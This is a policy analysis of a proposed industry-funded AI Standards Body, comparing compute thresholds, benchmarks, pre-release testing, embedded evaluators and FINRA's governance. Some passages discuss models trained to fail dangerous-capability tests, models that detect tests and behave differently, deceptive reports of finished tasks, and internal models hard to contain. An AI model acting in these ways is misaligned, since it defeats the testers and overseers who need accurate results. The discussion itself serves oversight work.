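The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model by computation alone. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply to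 "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million a year.

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be above the European threshold but below California's. California also counts later training, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning would be covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

| Rule | What brings a model in | Who sets or applies the line | What follows |
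|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission | Extra obligations for the developer |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | State legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Published safety documents and incident reports |
| US order of June 2026 | Score on classified cyber benchmarks | Director of the National Security Agency | Voluntary government access before release |
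| Hassabis's proposal | Scores on benchmarks still to be chosen | Standards Body | Voluntary testing, later a compulsory pass |

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell in advance whether it will apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) points out that developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training and regulators can verify the amount afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, the threshold also exempts small companies and universities. Benchmarks offer less certainty, since a lab cannot know exactly how a model will score until it has built most of it. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year from 2027, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

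Computation has become a poorer guide to ability. The research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team explained why in an article comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. They believe OpenAI made o1-high by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to reason. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the computation used for GPT-4o's original training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a benchmark of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on one of hard mathematics problems. A rule that only counts operations would treat the two models as nearly identical.

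Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much computation to train. Regulators usually count only the computation used to train the small model, so a capable model can fall far below the threshold.

Without extra training, a model may do better if its user lets it work on a problem for longer, or has it try many times and keeps the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. That is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of Europe's. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of these techniques stop helping after a certain point, so someone running an old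 model with 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it.

Training methods also keep getting more efficient. If the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2028, well under California's threshold. Meanwhile, companies are building larger models, and Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models could exceed a fixed compute threshold by 2030. Regulators could then examine many models that have become ordinary while missing some efficient ones that are dangerous.

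Benchmarks deal with most of this, because a model that scores well is covered however its developer trained it. But scores also depend on how testers run the model. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without. The Standards Body would have to decide which tools a model gets and how long it can spend on each question, and allowing too few tools or too little time would leave powerful models uncovered. A lab that wanted to avoid testing could also train a model to score just under the threshold, whereas a count of operations is harder to manipulate.

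Ansari seems right to treat compute thresholds as a useful first screen that regulators should not rely on alone. The Standards Body could require every developer above a modest compute figure to run the benchmarks, then test the models that score highly. It would also need a way to include strong models below that figure, as the European Commission has. Hassabis doesn't mention compute thresholds or explain why he preferred benchmarks, though the article with Epoch AI shows that people at his company had studied the weaknesses of such thresholds.

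### What a Frontier Lab would be asked to do

The body would encourage any organisation with a Frontier-class model to publish model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results), keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff, and fund enough safety and security research. Hassabis says "encouraged", and nothing in the essay makes these practices compulsory later. In the second stage the model has to pass, not the lab, so a lab with poor security could still get a safe model approved, even if it were easy to steal.

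California already requires the biggest American labs to do some of what is on Hassabis's list. Under SB 53, the developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it deploys the model, though a model card with the required information is enough. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased models from theft.

Hassabis expects labs to want the designation. "I think that's a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have," he told Axios. Prestige may attract labs while testing is voluntary, especially a young company trying to show customers that it belongs with Google and OpenAI. It would attract them less once the designation meant that a failed test could keep a product off the market.

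### The tests before release

The 30 days for voluntary review are a maximum, and Hassabis gives no minimum, so a lab could hand over its model two days before launch and still be taking part. The length of review had already been disputed in Washington, where some industry officials wanted the government to have only 14 days before the White House settled on 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government's 30 days come earlier because they end when selected partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

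The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and "other high-risk domains". For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, testers could also look for attempts to get round safety guardrails and for signs of deception. A biology test checks whether the model can help with something dangerous when a person asks, while a deception test checks whether it misleads the people in charge of it, for example by reporting that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

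Hassabis adds two practices that the assessment could check. Developers would put digital watermarks on AI-generated images so that software can recognise them later, and their models would produce their reasoning in text that people can read, which helps testers see how a model reached an answer. It is unclear whether an otherwise safe model would fail the assessment for lacking either one.

The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the labs, then build up the expertise to write its own held-out tests. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. It could also work with the government to encourage outside auditors, who would help with assessments and new benchmarks. It is harder to say whether such tests can measure the dangers reliably.

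The National Labs are sensible partners for the national security tests, because some of them design nuclear weapons and their staff can handle classified information that a private tester may never see. But Hassabis doesn't name the federal agencies that would also take part, or say how the work would be divided. One candidate, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does much of this work. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hassabis doesn't say whether the new body would replace CAISI, direct it or repeat its tests. In September, the planners of SAFA, the AI companies' own proposed body, had not yet decided whether it would run tests, 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*.

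Labs would also work with the body on critical flaws found after release, but Hassabis sets no deadline for reporting them. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### An invented example

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield AI, submits a new Frontier-class model to the Standards Body on day 1 and plans to release it on day 30. On day 12, a biology test suggests that the model can help a person with little training through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus.

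**Day 1.** In the voluntary version, Larkfield chooses to submit the model, and the body starts its tests. In the mandatory version, Larkfield has to pass them before it can deploy the model in the United States. Hassabis states a 30-day limit for the voluntary stage but none for the mandatory one. He also doesn't say what Larkfield must hand over. Testers could get the same access as a customer, or a copy without safeguards, which would tell them more about what the model can do if someone gets past them.

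**Day 12.** Under either version, the body would work with federal agencies or the National Labs on the biology tests. Hassabis doesn't say what it would do with a worrying result. It would presumably tell Larkfield and repeat the test. In the voluntary version, Larkfield could then add a filter, delay the launch or carry on as planned. In the mandatory version, the model might fail, depending on the pass mark, which is unknown.

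Larkfield has 18 days left, as long as the Commerce Department took in June to lift its order against Anthropic's models. If Larkfield trains a filter and resubmits the model on day 22, the body has to decide whether to repeat every test or only the biology ones. A full repeat would be safer because further training can change a model in unintended ways, but it would probably make Larkfield miss its date.

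**Day 30.** In the voluntary version, Larkfield can release the model even if the body still thinks it is dangerous. The body might publish its concern, though Hassabis doesn't say it could, and the government could step in with export controls as it did in June. In the mandatory version, Larkfield can't deploy the model in the American market until it passes. The wording leaves open whether Larkfield could launch it elsewhere before then.

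A compulsory review that is unfinished on day 30 creates a problem. If the model could go on sale by default, Larkfield would gain by answering the body's questions slowly. If the model had to wait, an understaffed body could delay a safe product for months, which would benefit Larkfield's competitors. A rule could pause the review period whenever the lab owed the body information and otherwise hold the body to a deadline, but Hassabis doesn't propose one.

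### The missing rules

The essay is a short public proposal, and the new body could write many of the missing rules itself, as FINRA does. Before testing became compulsory, though, Congress or a supervising agency would need to settle the ones that would determine how much power the body has over companies.

Hassabis says that models would have to pass the assessment but not what result counts as passing, which is the proposal's largest omission. The body could fail any model with a dangerous ability, or it could pass such a model if its safeguards are good enough. The second approach is closer to what AI companies already do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and describes their capability thresholds as points at which an ability would pose severe risk and "require new mitigations".

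Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. A test of ability alone would treat them alike. A test that included safeguards might pass Fable for general use and allow Mythos only for a small group of approved organisations. The second approach would keep more useful products available, but testers would have to judge how long the safeguards will hold, and Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's within days.

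Hassabis doesn't say who would make the decision either. Scientists can measure how much a model helps someone trying to grow a virus, but how much help is too much depends on what risks the public should bear and what it would lose if the model stayed off the market. The body's staff, its board or the agency above it could make that final judgement. Trump's order is clearer because it names the NSA's director to decide which models are covered.

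Hassabis provides no way for a company to appeal if its model fails. The federal scheme has a similar weakness. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that developers would have little ability to challenge a decision that their model was covered, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard and sets no deadlines for the government to respond. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that by early August the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The center argues that a president could use secret rules to favour one company over another, and wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. The same safeguards would suit the Standards Body, but appeals would have to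 be fast because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months.

Labs would be giving their most valuable unreleased products to an organisation whose board, as Hassabis described it to Axios, would include people from the industry, so they would want guarantees that competitors couldn't see those products. The June order at least requires protection for intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. But the public has an interest in disclosure, because customers learn very little from a secret pass. Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would publish its results. California offers one possible compromise. Developers there can remove trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

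The only penalty in the essay is exclusion from the American market. That is a severe punishment for failing the assessment, but it is badly suited to smaller offences, such as withholding a document or submitting a model slightly different from the one the company sells. Fines are the usual penalty for such offences. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it applies to, so a federal scheme would probably need higher fines.

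Hassabis doesn't say whether passing the tests should protect a developer from liability. If a model passed and then helped someone cause a disaster, the developer might argue in court that the model had met the official standard. While testing is voluntary, the risk of liability could also discourage labs from taking part, because a lab that received a warning and released its model anyway would have created evidence against itself.

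It is also uncertain how the procedure would apply to updates. Companies change their models after release by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and either can add abilities that the body never tested. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but largely leaves developers to define what is substantial. The Standards Body could set its own definition, perhaps by having labs rerun the benchmarks after each change and resubmit the model if its scores rise by a certain amount. Testing every update in full would be a mistake because it would delay repairs such as the filter that Anthropic added to Fable in June.

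Models that a company uses only internally would escape review, since both stages depend on release. This is a serious gap by Hassabis's own reasoning, because his essay warns about "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. A lab would probably use such a system for its own research long before selling it, and if the system deceived its developers or escaped their control, the harm could come before any pre-release test. The body might be able to use its power to coordinate a slowdown on this work, but it would first need to know about it. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law gives the state no right to test the models, so the state has only the developers' own accounts.

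## Could its tests measure the dangers reliably?

AI tests go out of date quickly, and developers can train models to do well on them. Hassabis offers four remedies in the essay: update the tests about every quarter, replace benchmarks that have become too easy, write secret tests, and encourage outside auditors. AI companies and independent testers tried versions of all four in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results.

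### How long a benchmark lasts

A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. This has happened to ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4, two of the hardest tests of the past two years. Neither measures danger, but both had expert designers and secret questions, so they give a fair idea of how long a good test stays useful.

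ARC Prize, a foundation that measures progress towards AGI, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The scores below come from the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026); its leaderboard, *Results*; and its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last figure in the "standard" column is from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard set-up is the same for every company's model, while the other uses memory features provided by the model's maker.

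| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Maker's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A body that reviewed its tests on a fixed date each quarter would have done so twice between this test's launch and the perfect score, in late June and late September. In June it would have had no reason to replace the test, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%. Ten weeks later the test was nearly useless for comparing the best models in their makers' set-ups, so the September review would have come too late.

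The scoring rule made the change look more sudden than it was. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the model made, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Models can therefore make a lot of progress while their scores stay low, so a regulator would do better to also track how many levels they complete.

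FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted longer. Epoch AI designed it as a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3% of them. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-6 Astra reached about 98% in September 2026, and by the end of that month GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% when Epoch AI tested it on the private problems. Four quarterly updates would have fitted between July 2025 and September 2026. There was also more warning. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that models had solved 42% of the problems at least once by the time GPT-5.4 had been tested.

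The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI released a revision in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. Expert mathematicians had written and checked the original problems, but finding the mistakes still took almost a year and help from AI. Similar errors in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is, because testers would mark some of its correct answers wrong.

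Replacing a saturated test can also be slow. When GPT-6 Astra beat ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize was still working out what its next benchmark should measure. To build ARC-AGI-3, it had set up its own game studio and tried its games on about 500 people. Epoch AI did have a replacement for its own saturated test ready on 1 September. It consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a computer to check the proofs. Astra solved two of them, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Standards Body would find Epoch AI's approach hardest to copy in biology, because no computer program can confirm that a new way of making a virus works, and a correct answer would itself be dangerous.

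### Secret tests

Hassabis wants the body to write held-out tests to prevent "overfitting", which happens when a model learns the features of a particular test without gaining the general ability the test is meant to measure. Secrecy helps, but the two ARC-AGI benchmarks before the latest one also used secret puzzles for official scores, and ARC Prize believes that frontier models overfitted to them anyway, intentionally or not.

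When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning matched colours to the number codes used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. The secret puzzles were similar in kind to the public ones, so a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. For its ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize published only 25 games, kept 110 private, and made the private ones harder and deliberately different. The Standards Body would have to do the same, which is much more work than writing new questions to an old pattern.

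The watchdog would also have to decide where to run the tests. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the watchdog has to send its questions there, where the developer could see them. ARC Prize calls half of its private games "semi-private" for this reason, and shows the other half to very few partners. The watchdog could avoid this by running the models on its own computers, but only if labs trusted it with copies.

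FrontierMath is a more encouraging example. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI had access to (11%). The numbers are small, but they show no sign that access helped, and nobody could have checked this without a held-out set. Even when a problem is kept secret, though, published work can help solve it. GPT-5.4 apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

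Past exposure to test material may greatly affect scores in cybersecurity, which the body would test directly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can take control of software that has known flaws. OpenAI thought Astra's past exposure to those flaws might affect the results, so it also used new tests. Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without the old flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Either score would probably worry a regulator, and memory may not explain the whole difference between them, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit.

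Developers' incentives would also change once tests decided whether a model could go on sale. Companies want high scores on ARC-AGI-3 for publicity, but they would want low scores on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Held-out tests are therefore even more important for the Standards Body than for the makers of ordinary benchmarks.

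### Settings and budgets

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the way testers run the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the official set-up, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead.

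ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up to compare companies fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since begun publishing both kinds of score. Publishing both suits a public leaderboard, but a regulator with a single pass mark has to choose one. If a hacking test disqualified any model that scored above 80%, a gap like Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 would let the model pass in one set-up and fail in the other. When testing for dangerous abilities, the watchdog should use the strongest set-up it can build, because a serious attacker would do the same.

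It would also need to give models several attempts and plenty of computing power. In the Erdős test, Astra had one try at each problem and a budget of $300. When Epoch AI allowed more tries and a larger budget, the model solved five problems instead of two. It solved two of the extra problems in only one attempt out of three, at a cost of $363 and $617. A test with one low-budget attempt could easily miss such an ability, while a criminal could keep trying until the model succeeded. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on computing across all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

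### From a test score to real harm

Even an accurate score on a biology test may be a poor measure of what people can do with the model. By 2025 the best models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether models would also help novices in a real laboratory.

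The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology questions switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

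The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

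This trial is good evidence that written tests overstated how much AI could help beginners in 2025. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

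The result doesn't establish how dangerous later models are. The AI group did most of its work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and specialised biology tools already reduce errors in analysing sequences. Users are also getting better at asking for help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The trial also didn't test people with scientific training, who could recognise bad advice and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

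Trials like this are too slow for the review Hassabis proposes. The laboratory work alone took almost twice as long as his 30-day maximum, and the results came out six months after that work ended. But the Standards Body could run such trials continuously on models already in use, and learn which test scores correlate with real help in a laboratory. It could then set a better-supported pass mark for new models, though it would always rely partly on evidence about older ones.

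### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have recently found that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. A good score on a deception test could therefore mean that a model is honest, or only that it behaves honestly when it detects a test.

This makes a pass less informative than a failure. Testers who catch a model lying have learned something important, but they can't be sure how a model that passes will behave with customers. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help, because a model that recognised the test could meet the higher standard too. Testers would need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning and records of what it did in ordinary work. Hassabis's request for reasoning that people can read would help, provided the text reflects how the model reached its decision.

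### What outside evaluators need

Outsiders have tested unreleased models for years. OpenAI has supported such work since GPT-4, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. But the testers have often had too little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, complained of this after testing OpenAI's o3 and said that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

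In autumn 2026 the labs began to offer much more. Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, see how the company decides to release it, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

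Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

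OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if it kept a warning from the public until after a model's release.

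These arrangements would address several weaknesses of a short review. An evaluator who stays for months can repeat a doubtful test, compare how a model behaves in tests and in daily use, and find out whether the developer trained it on similar questions. But evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, said Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes.

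The labs have granted all this access voluntarily, and nobody has settled how to fund evaluators without making them depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Writing those standards would be a useful first job for Hassabis's proposed watchdog. He doesn't mention giving outside auditors access during training, which is probably what they need most.

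### Models that stay inside the lab

Better tests would not close the plan's gap for models that a lab uses only internally. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

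Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The report is based on what employees told a news outlet. Outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are, which is a reason to want independent testers inside the companies.

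Even a model that is released to the public may be used inside the company for some time before its review. On 1 August OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten open mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Generative AI. It released the model about a month later. A 30-day review before release would have started around the time those solutions appeared, when the model was already doing advanced research inside the company.

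A strict pass mark could make this worse. A lab that expected its best model to fail could keep it in-house, use it to build the next one, and submit only weaker models to the watchdog. The public would be safer from customers misusing the models, but the risk from the strongest systems would remain, and fewer outsiders would know about it.

METR has already shown that outsiders can test labs' internal models. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. So Google had accepted outside testing of internal models months before Hassabis published a plan that leaves them out. The Standards Body could adopt the same practice by starting its review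 when a lab first uses a Frontier-class model internally, whether or not the lab plans to sell it.

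## Could a body paid for by the labs be independent of them?

Hassabis wants AI companies to pay for most of the Standards Body because thorough testing takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. Thomas suggested a FINRA-style body for AI in April, three months before Hassabis did.

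The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Hassabis relies on federal oversight and the make-up of the board to prevent it. He described a board with an independent majority to Axios, but the essay doesn't include that requirement, so the labs could still hold most of the seats under it. He has not said who would choose the members, how the labs would divide the bill, or what would happen if one of them stopped paying. American law and FINRA's own rules settle all of these questions for stockbrokers.

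### How FINRA works

The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* requires brokers to join FINRA, mainly exempting those that trade only on an exchange where they are members. Expulsion from FINRA therefore puts most firms out of the business. The Code also limits how FINRA can use this power. FINRA must generally admit any registered broker, charge reasonable fees and divide them fairly, give members fair representation in choosing its directors, and hold fair disciplinary hearings. Its rules may not burden competition more than the law's purposes require.

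FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million for the year. About two thirds comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of people it registers. Another quarter comes from charges for particular services, such as registration and qualification exams. Most of the rest comes from stock exchanges that pay FINRA to supervise their markets. Investment Executive's *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate* puts the minimum annual fee at $1,200.

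FINRA's board approves the budget each year and aims to break even over time. It tries to keep a reserve of at least a year's spending, which it built from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange. The board can return some of the money when fees bring in too much, and it approved $150 million in rebates in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

FINRA's budget assumes that it will collect no fines, and staff pay does not depend on them, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of fine money, which can go only to certain purposes, such as educating investors. FINRA therefore has little financial reason to fine firms unfairly. These rules do not remove the opposite temptation to go easy on the firms whose fees pay staff salaries.

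FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for the public and one for FINRA's chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. They outnumber the industry's governors but hold only half the seats, so the independent majority Hassabis described would be a slightly stricter requirement. The board can grow to 25 members, and any added seats would go to public governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, including three from small firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes, so the industry's governors have a say in who represents the public.

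The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can change or delete them. A firm or broker accused of misconduct first goes before a FINRA hearing panel. FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026) explains that the loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council and then to the SEC. A further appeal can go to a federal appeals court.

Washington's control was once much looser. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975, 41 years after creating the SEC, Congress gave it much more power to review disciplinary decisions, rewrite rules and enforce the law itself. If the Standards Body began with equally light supervision, AI companies could release many generations of models before Congress tightened it.

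### FINRA's record

Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (Fortune, 21 July 2026) reports many complaints that FINRA is too soft on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over small investors. Whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at big firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay a few million dollars occasionally than spend what it takes to comply.

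Kahn also reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to previously expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have had the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, and one year is a short test of a new power. Still, disagreement over borderline cases does not easily explain why FINRA labeled none of the 13.

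The best-known failure involved the financier Allen Stanford, who fraudulently sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board reported that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The predecessor never investigated whether the certificates were fraudulent, partly because staff were unsure that they counted as securities under federal law. The committee also criticised FINRA's examinations of Bernard Madoff's brokerage, which missed his even larger fraud.

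Industry funding doesn't seem to explain much of the Stanford case. The SEC, a public agency, did no better, and its inspector general later found that staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. Doubt about the limits of FINRA's authority mattered more. The Standards Body could face similar doubt about its authority over models that a lab never releases.

### The constitutional challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, sued in October 2022, asking the courts to declare FINRA unconstitutional. Seven months earlier, a FINRA panel had found that Alpine misused customers' money and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In 2023, while Alpine was appealing, FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm, saying it had broken a cease-and-desist order more than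 35,000 times.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules to match. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), and the case went back to the district court.

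Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the suit on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims, finding that it is a private body and that the SEC has final authority over nearly everything it does. The remaining claim concerned jury trials, and Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). FINRA has kept its powers, but one of Alpine's lawyers said Alpine would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

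FINRA still faces other legal challenges. In June a different appeals court ruled against a firm owner who said FINRA had no power over him, but expressed doubts about the lack of jury trials (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that neither FINRA nor an AI version of it can be lawful. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only officials appointed by the president, or in another way Congress allows, may wield executive power, and nobody at FINRA is appointed that way. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief making this argument in another pending case. Courts have so far rejected the argument because they treat FINRA as private.

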